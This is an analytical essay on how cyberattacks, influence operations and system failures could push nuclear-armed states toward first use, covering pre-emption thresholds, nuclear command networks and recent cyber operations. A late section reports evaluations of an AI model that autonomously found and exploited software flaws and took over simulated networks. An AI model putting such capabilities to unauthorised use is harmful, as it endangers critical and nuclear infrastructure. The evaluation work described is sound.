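# Cyberattacks, influence on decision-makers and system failures as threats to strategic stability

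## Strategic stability and the three kinds of threat to it

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. The idea took shape in the United States during the 1950s, when both superpowers were building forces that a well-planned surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground. It has influenced arms control and the design of nuclear forces ever since. Those forces now depend on digital systems to carry many of their warnings, messages and orders, which exposes them to three kinds of threat. The first is a classical cyberattack, in which an adversary breaks into a computer system to spy on it, disable it or alter its data. The second, referred to here as cyber-cognitive influence, is an adversary's use of digital means to change what leaders perceive or believe, whether or not any computer is broken into.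 The third is a glitch, a system failure that no adversary caused and no designer foresaw.

Whether any of these threats could lead to nuclear use depends on what strategic stability consists of, and people who use the term disagree about that.

### Narrow and broad meanings

Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms treaty talks, noticed three uses of the term "strategic stability". James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, set them out in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In the narrowest use, the term means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). A broader use refers to the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest refers to a region or world where states live in peace and harmony.

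American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense, but Russian officials, in Acton's account, have used the phrase much more loosely. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has applied it to missile defences, which fit the narrow sense because they could blunt Russian retaliation, but also to imbalances in conventional forces, which fit it less easily. In much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed, writers treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and so doubt that it applies to relations between China and a much stronger United States. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses the narrow sense as its baseline for comparing countries, and notes how closely that sense follows a joint Soviet-American statement on future arms negotiations. Trenin wants an updated definition covering ways of preventing military confrontation between any nuclear-armed states, including the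 regional rivals.

Acton argues that definitions should be judged by their conceptual clarity, and the narrow sense of strategic stability is clearer than the broad ones. Under the broad senses, almost any hostile act counts as destabilising. A cyberattack on a bank would qualify because it worsens relations, even if it gave nobody a reason to launch a missile. The broad senses still have some merit, since wars between states usually have political causes that no arrangement of missiles removes.

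Under his own preferred definition, which is narrower still, a crisis is unstable only if one side might use nuclear weapons first because it fears the other is about to do so. That excludes a state that uses them first to avoid losing a conventional war. This seems too strict for judging digital threats, because a digital attack on a country's conventional forces might create that motive. Still, fear of the other side's first move is central to the theory.

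### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players' expectations about each other could lead them to an outcome neither wants. The version in Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows this about the other.

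Schelling tried to model how fear of attack could feed on itself until one side fires, and at first he could not. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that probability is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back, and worrying about the other's worry doesn't change their choice. If it is 0.8 for both, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point is 0.5. Among calculating players with good information, fear of attack therefore either has no effect on the decision or leads both sides to attack immediately, without any gradual build-up.

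The spiral appears when Schelling relaxes either the assumption that people act only on decisions or the assumption that they have accurate information. In the first case, a frightened householder may fire without deciding to, and his visible nerves make the burglar more nervous. In the second, a warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. For the same spending, tuning it to miss fewer attacks makes it raise more false alarms. A state that grows more afraid will rationally tune its system to miss fewer attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to do the same. Schelling found that two identical rivals would do best to agree to have no warning systems at all. An agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how long the other will wait to be sure of an attack.

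This argument is theoretical and uses payoffs chosen for convenience. Still, it shows that the danger of compounding fear depends on decision-makers' nerves and the quality of the warning they receive. Digital interference and digital failure can affect both.

### Retaliation, warning and command

Strategists settled on making a first strike pointless through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson traces the two parts of this idea to books published in 1946. William Borden expected a nuclear war to open with attacks on the enemy's own atomic forces. Bernard Brodie thought that no victory would be worth having if retaliation followed it. Borden's kind of war rewards whoever strikes first when forces are vulnerable, but if enough forces would survive to retaliate, Brodie's point holds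 and neither side needs to hurry.

American planners therefore kept some bombers in the air, dispersed missiles among hardened silos and put others in submarines. In the foreword to the same volume, Schelling recalls Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, telling the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building forces that could survive an attack. When some wondered why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara replied that the Soviets could not consider attacking unless they thought themselves vulnerable to a pre-emptive strike. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) concluded in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that cutting the superpowers' offensive forces would do little for stability, and might harm it, unless the remaining weapons were also based more safely.

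A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming warheads but before they land. This saves missiles in fixed silos from destruction, but it relies heavily on the sensors. If the warning is false, the launch is first use rather than retaliation. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, list launch on warning among the changes that nations might make if new technology put their forces at risk. Their examples of such threats include AI-enabled surveillance that helps precise weapons find mobile missiles and submarines, and cyber operations that cut those forces off from the leaders who command them.

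The possibility of cutting forces off matters because a surviving weapon is no use if nobody can order it to fire. NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, is the people, sensors, links and procedures that connect leaders to nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes its parts:

- Early-warning satellites and radars detect events such as missile launches.
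- Command systems assemble the data for political leaders and commanders, and let them send instructions.
- Redundant communication networks carry those instructions in a form that the recipients can authenticate.
- Units on land, in the air and under the sea receive and check the orders, and report back on their own condition.

The American system also includes an airborne command centre, the E-4B, and navy aircraft that keep in contact with the missile submarines. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, a study of NC3 for a Washington research institute, worries most about decapitation, an attack that kills the president and the designated successors and damages the system enough to prevent retaliation. In his view this is the only plausible route to victory in a nuclear war. Even if this claim is too strong, second-strike capability depends on communication links as well as surviving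 weapons, because a submarine can survive an attack and still never receive the order to respond.

Those links have to meet two demands, which specialists call the always/never requirement. Weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. These demands conflict. As Lindsay explains, weapons kept ready for immediate use are more likely to go off when nobody wants them to, while weapons with more safeguards are more likely to be destroyed or disabled before anyone can use them. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes the same conflict in a crisis. A state that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-level commanders decide on use. That helps meet the "always" demand but weakens political control over the decision, and Arceneaux argues that it makes nuclear use more likely even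 if neither side crosses a red line.

Lindsay suggests that hackers who cripple an enemy's NC3 undermine "always", while glitches and confusion undermine "never". This is only a good first approximation, because a radio link that fails from age also stops an order from arriving, and Lindsay himself imagines intruders who trigger weapons, some of them by mistake.

### Three routes to nuclear use

How a nuclear war might start matters as much as how likely it is, because a measure that closes one route to war can leave another open. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) distinguishes three such routes.

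Nuclear use is deliberate when a state chooses it as a strategy. For much of the Cold War, the United States expected Soviet armies to quickly overrun NATO's forces in Europe in a conventional war, and it planned to use nuclear weapons to prevent that.

Inadvertent use occurs when a conventional war turns nuclear without the parties intending it. Acton (2018) gives an example of entanglement, the sharing of sensors, links, sites or weapons platforms between nuclear and conventional missions. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space and could help it shoot down satellites. In a conventional war, the United States might bomb those radars only to protect its satellites, and Russia could mistake the bombing for the start of a nuclear attack.

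Accidental use is use that no authorised person chose. For example, a crew might misunderstand an order and launch a missile that its government never meant to fire.

If a president sees a false warning in peacetime, believes it and orders a launch, the definitions above make this closer to deliberate use on a false premise than to an accident, because an authorised person chose to launch. Many people would still call it an accident, and it would surely count as accidental war as strategists of the 1950s and 1960s understood the term, which Gavin (2026) describes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* as a conflict that neither side wanted. The distinction matters in practice because better locks on the weapons prevent a launch that nobody ordered, but they don't stop a president who has the codes and believes a false warning.

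Accidental use also complicates the definition of stability. If stability means the absence of incentives, two rivals could be stable and still suffer an accident, because accidents can happen without incentives. Schneider avoids the problem by defining nuclear stability as the chance of nuclear use, whatever its cause. One could instead keep the narrow definition and treat accidents as a separate but related danger, since a state that thinks its rival is accident-prone has one more reason to expect an attack.

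### When striking first looks better than waiting

A simple formula shows when fear of attack would make striking first look better than waiting to a leader in a crisis. Let F be the loss from striking first, S the loss from waiting if the enemy then strikes first, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack. Waiting brings no loss if peace holds, so its expected loss is p × S. Striking first looks better when p × S is greater than F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/S. This ratio is the pre-emption threshold. If F = 80 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.8, so the leader would have to think an attack more than 80 per cent likely before striking first looked better.

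Ellsberg (1960) introduced the threshold as the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. His formula assigns a value to each outcome, including peace. The threshold is the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first. Setting peace at zero and treating the other outcomes as losses reduces this to F/S.

In the formula, one side's second-strike capability raises the other side's F, because a first strike is ruinous against a rival that can always retaliate. As F approaches S, the threshold approaches 1, and a leader would rather wait even when certain that an attack is coming. Ellsberg used the same reasoning against a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The missiles would barely have raised the Soviet F, because a good Soviet first strike would have destroyed them.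 But they would have raised the Soviet S sharply, because they would have made an American first strike much more damaging. The plan would therefore have lowered the Soviet threshold, even though it looked like added deterrence.

Damage to NC3 can have a similar effect. An attack that severs a command link might leave the victim unable to respond if the enemy struck next. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, suggests that going second would then mean a worse chance of survival, less hope of forcing the enemy to stop, and less certainty of destroying the enemy in return. If S rises from 100 to 160, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

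The damage lowers the threshold only if it hurts the victim's second strike more than its first. A severed link may also hamper the first strike, and if F rose in the same proportion, from 80 to 128, the threshold would stay at 0.8. The condition is plausible for backup links that a state would need mainly after an attack, or where leaders still control their forces but expect to lose control soon. It is much less plausible for a general breakdown of communications.

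A threshold of 0.5 is still very high, because in an ordinary week no government puts the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere near that. With F at 80, S would have to reach 8,000 to bring the threshold down to 0.01. Changes in F and S therefore matter mainly when something else has already made p large. This fits Acton's reading of Schelling, in which the fear of surprise attack is not the main cause of war but could break relations already under severe strain.

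The formula omits many factors, including irrationality. Davis concluded, from invented scenarios checked against psychological research, that most of the likely paths to a first strike involve desperate, fatalistic leaders who feel compelled to act and give worst cases too much weight. He also saw some cause for optimism, because political leaders are rarely overawed by technical military calculations and care greatly about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. The threshold could therefore be wrong in either direction.

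The formula also ignores the value of delay. Suppose F = 80, S = 100 and a leader puts p at 0.9. Striking now means a loss of 80 and waiting means an expected loss of 90, so the formula favours striking. But if the leader could check whether the attack was real and still strike before it arrived, the expected loss would be only 0.9 × 80, or 72, because there is a one in ten chance that the alarm is false and nothing happens. An immediate strike is attractive when the leader believes there is no time to check, and forces that can survive an attack are valuable partly because they provide that time.

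Comparing the consequences of striking and waiting cannot describe accidental use, because accidental use involves no choice. Ellsberg did see an indirect connection, in that the worse a first strike looks compared with waiting, the more care leaders will take to prevent accidents, false alarms and unauthorised acts. "Strike" here also means an all-out attack. Acton thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down, and the consequences of doing that would be different and much harder to estimate.

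### Sorting the three threats

The three kinds of threat differ in intent and target. A glitch is a threat that no adversary intended. The other two are deliberate, but classical cyberattacks act on machines, while cyber-cognitive influence acts on beliefs.

| Threat | Did an adversary intend it? | What it acts on | What it moves in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical cyberattack | Yes | A machine | Raises the victim's S; may lower the attacker's F |
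| Cyber-cognitive influence | Yes | A belief | Mainly p; sometimes the believed size of F or S |
| Glitch | No | A machine, and through it sometimes a belief | p after a false warning; S after a lost link; nothing if a weapon fires without a decision |

A classical cyberattack can change both sides' calculations. An attacker that believes it has disabled the enemy's retaliation will expect to lose less by striking first. If its F falls from 80 to 40 while its S stays at 100, its threshold falls to 0.4. The victim's threshold moves only if the victim finds out, since F and S depend on what leaders perceive. A secret, successful intrusion into NC3 therefore makes the attacker bolder while the victim feels as safe as before. Discovery changes the victim's S, and probably p as well, because a severed command link looks like preparation for something worse.

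Influence operations affect p most directly. They can also lower it by persuading a government that real preparations for an attack are only an exercise. The effects of the threats can combine. Suppose that in a crisis a leader puts p at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.8. False reports that raise p to 0.6 would not by themselves make striking first look like the better choice, and neither would a severed link that lowers the threshold to 0.5. Both together would, because p would then be above the threshold.

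A glitch can change different terms in the formula, depending on what fails. A false missile warning raises p and a failed link raises S, just as a planted warning or sabotage would. A leader who sees only the symptom has the same numbers to work with whether the cause is a glitch or an attack, at least until someone finds out which it was. A glitch that releases a weapon without a human decision falls outside the formula, so "never" is the half of the always/never requirement that matters most for accidental use.

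The three kinds of threat are not always easy to tell apart. Lindsay points out that even the best hackers make mistakes, and an intruder who only meant to spy may crash a warning system by accident. Such a crash counts as a classical cyberattack because a glitch, by definition, is not caused by an adversary, but to operators in the control room it would look much like a glitch.

A forged radar track is harder to classify because the intruder breaks into a machine in order to change a belief, which makes it both a classical cyberattack and cyber-cognitive influence. It changes p, whereas ordinary sabotage would change S. Schneider judges cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to be the most dangerous for escalation, and the formula suggests one reason why that might be right. Raising S from 100 to 160 still leaves the threshold at 0.5, but a convincing picture of incoming missiles could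 take p close to 1 within minutes. That is above almost any threshold, except that of a leader for whom striking first would be as ruinous as being struck.

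## What a cyberattack could do to nuclear forces and their command

Hackers must get into the relevant systems before they can cut a command link, spoil a missile's guidance or show a leader a convincing picture of missiles that do not exist. The danger from classical cyberattacks therefore depends heavily on which parts of a nuclear force hackers can reach, what they can do there and how long the effect would last.

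### Access, exploit and effect

A cyberattack has three stages: access, exploit and effect. Access means getting data or commands into the target system through a network connection, a radio signal, a tampered component or a person with a pass to the building. An exploit uses a flaw to make the system do something its owners did not intend. The effect is the result the attacker wanted, such as a copied file or a blank radar screen. Each stage can fail separately. An attacker may know of a flaw in a machine but have no way to reach that machine, or may have access to an office network for years without finding a way to prevent a missile launch.

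Attackers usually aim to steal data, block a service or falsify data. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that some specialists reserve the word "attack" for sabotage and call theft "exploitation". Victims will find that distinction hard to apply. As Lindsay points out, spies and saboteurs get in by the same methods, and a program that only gathers information might later download something destructive.

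Attacking NC3 also takes a lot of preparation. Lindsay's list includes long reconnaissance, expertise in the particular weapon system, rehearsals good enough to convince commanders, and some idea of how the enemy's staff would cope once their equipment started to fail. Engineers can test or simulate a nuclear weapon design and then build many copies, but hackers have to build nearly every operation afresh for its target. They also cannot demonstrate it beforehand, because the victim would then fix the flaw. An attacker would therefore want other forces to fall back on if the operation failed or was discovered. Lindsay concludes that other nuclear powers are the most likely intruders, and that terrorists and other non-state groups have little chance of success.

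### What hackers could reach

Schneider asks how an attacker would get into each part of a nuclear force and how much would then stop working. Much of this has to be judgement, since the designs are secret.

Schneider considers sensors poor targets. A modern early-warning network combines satellites, aircraft and ground stations, and an attacker would need a separate way in and a separate exploit for each type. Software that compares many sensors can also discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. A disabled satellite might stay out of action for a long time, but the other sensors would cover much of the gap. For example, if any one of five sensors would give enough warning, and an attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all five is roughly 1 in 3,000. If all five contain the same flawed part, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent.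 Schneider therefore makes exceptions for sensors bought in bulk from one vendor and for any sensor that is the only source of a particular warning.

The centres that process this data are more tempting targets, because one successful attack could affect everything that passes through them. An attacker might go after the building's electricity, cooling, disk drives or door security. Schneider thinks the most capable states could manage this, but generators and manual procedures would probably soon restore service, so the attack would mainly help someone who planned to strike before then. An attacker could also go through the centre's radio, fibre-optic and satellite connections, although many of these can only be attacked from close by. Schneider considers a third kind of attack the most dangerous, in which the attacker leaves the centre running and changes its data.

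An attacker would also need a separate exploit for most delivery platforms (the submarines, aircraft and missile launchers that carry the weapons). A hacked bomber might be out of action at least until its crew or engineers found the fault, but other bombers would still work. A flaw shared by a whole class of platforms, for example in aircraft electronics or missile-silo software, would matter far more. The United States and Russia have fewer platforms than during the Cold War, so each loss matters more. A state that relied entirely on aircraft would be especially exposed, because a single flaw in how they navigate or receive orders could affect its whole force.

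The weapons themselves are harder to reach, and Schneider thinks an attack on them would create the greatest potential for deliberate nuclear use. An attacker would have to tamper with the supply of components such as semiconductors, which takes years. But the fault could then go unnoticed in many weapons, and removing it would mean finding and replacing the part in every one. Dependence on satellite navigation is another shared weakness. Weapons that use only on-board instruments avoid it but are somewhat less precise. Schneider suggests that a state with this kind of hidden access might risk a first strike, confident that the enemy could not retaliate. That would take extraordinary confidence, because if a sabotaged chip disabled 98 per cent of a force of 400 warheads, eight would still work, and the attacker could not realistically test the figure in advance.

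Command nodes, the places from which leaders and senior commanders issue orders, are the hardest targets to get into, and an attack on them would have the worst consequences. There are few of them, they have few connections, and much of the traffic runs one way. To get in, an attacker would have to tamper with fibre-optic cables inside the enemy's territory or intercept encrypted satellite or radio traffic from within line of sight. Having so few nodes makes the system fragile, but states accept this because each extra node would be another place from which a rogue officer could order a launch. The damage might last only until a backup such as an airborne command post took over, or much longer if the attack reached the backups too.

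The links between all these parts differ in how hard they are to attack. To interfere with a radio relay, an attacker must be within range and usually has to break the encryption too, which is very difficult to do to many relays at once. Satellite links are easier to attack because their ground stations often stay in one place. Cables on home territory are the most secure and undersea cables much less so, though a commander can use a cable only by getting to one end of it. Jamming lasts only as long as the attacker keeps it up, but a cut cable or corrupted equipment stays out of service until repaired.

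Most of these effects end sooner once the owner discovers them, because the owner can usually repair the system or work around the damage. War shortens them too. Lindsay expects that bombing and the enemy's switch to reserve modes would change the systems the hackers had studied. An attacker who waited might therefore lose access, which is a reason to act quickly.

### Few large hubs or many small nodes

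Schneider argues more broadly that a network's shape explains both how well a cyberattack would work and what kind of nuclear use might follow. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. If many paths connect many small nodes, information can travel around a gap, so the network keeps working even after losing a large share of its nodes. This result comes from percolation theory, which studies how much of a network can be removed before the rest is no longer connected. If a few hubs carry everything and there are few paths between them, even an isolated attack can cause widespread failure.

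States still have good reasons to build networks with central hubs. The hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can do what, which is useful if the network carries orders to nuclear forces. A network that was resilient, efficient and tightly controlled would be complex and expensive.

Schneider combines this choice with entanglement and predicts a different result for each combination:

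| | Few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, multiple paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional parts entangled** | Inadvertent nuclear use is likeliest | Accidental nuclear use is likeliest |
| **Nuclear and conventional parts separate** | Deliberate nuclear use is likeliest | Hackers can do the least damage, but the network costs the most and works least efficiently |

The prediction of deliberate use depends on the attacker being certain. If a few hubs hold the nuclear network together and serve no other purpose, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to spread. In the earlier formula, this lowers both the attacker's expected loss from striking first and its pre-emption threshold.

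When the same hubs serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an attacker is less sure what it is hitting. A state fighting a conventional war has good reason to attack a centre that directs enemy aircraft, and may not realise that the centre also handles nuclear warning. The victim then loses part of its nuclear network and could feel pressure to escalate, although neither side wanted to escalate when the war began.

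When a network has many small, entangled nodes, no single target is as valuable, and attackers cannot be sure of doing lasting damage. However, the owners may not understand their own network well enough to foresee what a small attack would do to it. Schneider expects accidents in such networks. Complexity alone would not cause a missile launch, but she argues that states that fear hackers may put forces on alert or give lower-level commanders authority to use weapons. A minor fault could then have much worse consequences.

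The safest arrangement has many small nodes and separate missions, but it requires a state to pay for two sets of equipment and accept slower operations.

Real nuclear forces span several cells. For most of the nuclear age, launch warning relied on a few satellites that were rarely used for conventional missions, which puts it in the cell for deliberate use. The United States now has many more sensors, which serve both nuclear and conventional missions and so fall under accidental use. Their data flows into increasingly centralised processing centres, which fall under inadvertent use. Aircraft that carry both kinds of weapon also fall under inadvertent use, because they are scarce and an enemy would want to destroy them in a conventional war. Making one part of the system more resilient can leave another part more dangerous.

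The table contains hypotheses that Schneider derived from theory, and nobody can test them against a record of nuclear wars. She also cites the internet's ability to survive the random loss of a great many nodes, but attackers choose their targets. Removing the internet's most heavily connected hubs does far more damage than removing the same number of ordinary nodes, so having many nodes protects a nuclear network only if its traffic is spread across them.

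### Why falsified data worries Schneider most

Schneider considers attacks that falsify data more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut systems down. She expects access to become easier as militaries learn to insert malicious code by radio, particularly for states that already collect a lot of data over wireless links. Blocking a centre for long, by contrast, requires overcoming its backups or reaching well-protected cables.

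False data also gets past several of the usual defences. Operators notice a power failure and start the generator, but a centre processing false reports appears to work normally, so they have no reason to switch to the backup. Comparing sensors helps against a false reading from one of them, but much less if the attacker alters the data after the centre has merged it. Attackers can also manipulate the merging algorithms, and as these grow more complicated, operators understand less about how they reach their results.

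Operators may believe forged data in a warning system, or they may discover the forgery and stop trusting any of the system's data. Schneider stresses this loss of trust, which she thinks even a small manipulation could cause. Even a forgery too clumsy to fool anybody could therefore leave a government without a warning system it trusts during a crisis.

She expects the outcome to be accidental nuclear use, through bad information or panic. The word "accidental" fits a crew that acts on a forged order better than it fits a president who is misled by false information and orders retaliation, which is closer to deliberate use on a false premise.

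Schneider also reports evidence on the other side. In war games and in past false alarms between the United States and the Soviet Union, people have tended to be very cautious about signs of nuclear attack, especially when they knew the systems might have cyber vulnerabilities. She also gives no probability for a successful forgery. Her ranking seems reasonable as a comparison between types of attack, but it doesn't show that any of them is likely.

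### What has happened so far

The best-known attack on a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 after it had damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The program changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings recorded earlier. It reached the plant's control network even though that network had no internet connection. But the operation took many years and, as Futter notes, caused limited destruction and no deaths. Lindsay adds that the target was only a fuel plant, and expects a working nuclear force to be considerably harder to attack.

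On 24 February 2022, around the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces and civilians across Europe both used the network, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attackers did their damage through equipment on the ground, and the satellite survived. An attack on a shared communications system can therefore spread well beyond its apparent military purpose, and entanglement creates the same problem for nuclear links.

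The United States has since begun to acknowledge its own operations. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, officials said that Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, had supported the mission, but gave no details (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to unnamed officials cited in The Record's later report, *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, the hackers attacked a separate military system connected to the sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, which helped to stop Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft.

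The role of hacking is less clear in the operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and other agencies had helped to "create a pathway" for the forces. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas. According to SecurityWeek, unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that hackers cut the power and restored it within minutes. However, Venezuela's energy minister shared a video of physical damage to transmission equipment, and CyberScoop questions whether hacking was the decisive cause. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that Cyber Command may have provided reconnaissance, disruption or both. Although the United States has acknowledged Cyber Command's involvement,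 the blackout is weak evidence of what hackers can do on their own.

Caine was more direct about the attack when the United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026. In Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026), he describes Cyber Command and Space Command as among the "first movers" and says their operations disrupted communications and sensor networks. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, sees this as evidence that cyber operations can help a dominant attacker a great deal, but that their impact is significant only briefly once a war starts. The short duration of the impact agrees with Lindsay's expectation about reserve modes and changing systems.

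None of these is a known attack on NC3. Iran and Venezuela have no nuclear weapons, and Viasat is a commercial network. The closest public cases have been reported but not admitted. Lindsay cites an American effort to interfere with North Korean missiles before or during launch, and a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing for degrading Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces, which Warsaw Pact officials learned about from spies. Someone may still have broken into NC3 without it becoming public, because a successful intruder would keep quiet and a victim probably would too.

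The recent operations suggest that a leading power can blind or confuse a closed military network at a time of its choosing. This matters for NC3, which also consists of sensors and communications. But an air raid needs the defences to fail only while the aircraft are overhead, and it may succeed even if a few missile crews manage to fire. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state must keep almost every path to retaliation blocked until its own weapons have destroyed the enemy's.

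### What AI changes

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, among the users.

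Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two skills that a hacker needs, finding a flaw and developing an exploit to use it. The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better.

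The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

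The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can carry out complete cyberattacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed an attack on a second network, which included industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed that attack.

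The results are impressive, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and every attempt began after the attacker had gained access. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

That leaves out much of the difficulty of attacking an isolated military system. Anyone can copy a browser or operating system and attack it thousands of times in private, but a missile's control software isn't available in this way, and without a copy an AI model has little to examine. An attacker who can write exploits still needs a way to tamper with a cable inside a guarded base or place a chip in a warhead, and still doesn't know how an enemy's officers would respond if their screens went blank. AI seems to have made exploits much easier to develop, but gaining access and rehearsing the effect still depend largely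 on spies and engineers.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* suggests that the gap may be narrower than this. It cites an unnamed official who described a test in which Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner, however, told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to the head of the NSA, which declined to comment. Because American intelligence agencies took part in the test, it does not show that an outsider could have reached the systems. It does suggest that the systems contain flaws an AI model can find, and that they have relied heavily on secrecy and isolation for protection.

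The states most likely to benefit are therefore those that can already get in. An intelligence service that has stolen a copy of some control software, or has a foothold in a supplier's network, could use such a model to do in days what once took a team of specialists months. Ordinary criminals would gain much less against NC3, even with the same model, and they may soon have a similar one. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download lagged the best ones in cyber skills by six to ten months. It has since measured a smaller gap, but it doesn't know whether those models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

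Defenders can use the same tools, and the owner of a nuclear system already has the source code and permission to test it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, worked through dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. For nuclear forces, much will depend on how quickly owners can fix the flaws they find. A browser company can release a fix overnight, but nobody will change the software in a missile silo without long testing, and the flaw remains until the testing is done.

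## Whether cyberattacks make nuclear use more likely

According to Schneider's 2026 review, most studies of cyber operations and nuclear weapons conclude that the operations make nuclear use more likely. The usual argument is that hackers can get into a nuclear state's NC3, and that a state that discovered or suspected an intrusion would doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That doubt would give it a reason to use its weapons early, loosen control over them or put them on higher alert. Every step of this argument is open to dispute, and some scholars think an undetected intrusion would be more dangerous than a detected one.

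### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

The claim that hackers could get into nuclear command systems is fairly easy to defend. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) notes that technical experts broadly agree perfect network security is impossible. In 1979 a task group at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile". *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) cites this judgement and a 2015 audit that still found gaps in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

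Hackers who got into an enemy's command system might still be unable to prevent a launch. Acton thinks a "kill switch" for the whole system is fanciful, because a state with enough time could find a way to send the launch order without electronics. At best, hackers would have a "pause button" that delayed some forces longer than others. The delay would matter most if missiles were already on their way to the hacked state.

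Experts on these systems disagree about the danger. Acton cites three Russian experts, one a former general in the country's missile force, who wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated and in all probability safe from hackers. Another influential Russian scholar said at about the same time that cyber weapons could paralyse the entire command system. Chinese analysts worry about their own country's NC3. The argument from fear applies if a government believes that hackers could succeed, even if that belief is wrong.

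A state may not discover a cyberattack on its nuclear forces, because a skilled intruder leaves little to find. In the extreme case, it would learn of the attack only when it tried to launch its missiles and could not. Until then it would have no new reason to be afraid. However, Acton argues that the difficulty of detection can itself cause fear. A government that thinks its rival is very skilled will not be much reassured by finding nothing. It may also blame hackers for a fault in an ageing component, and the operators may encourage this if their superiors would otherwise blame them. Fear can therefore arise without any intrusion, and it may last longer than the fear caused by a false missile warning, which ends when no missiles arrive.

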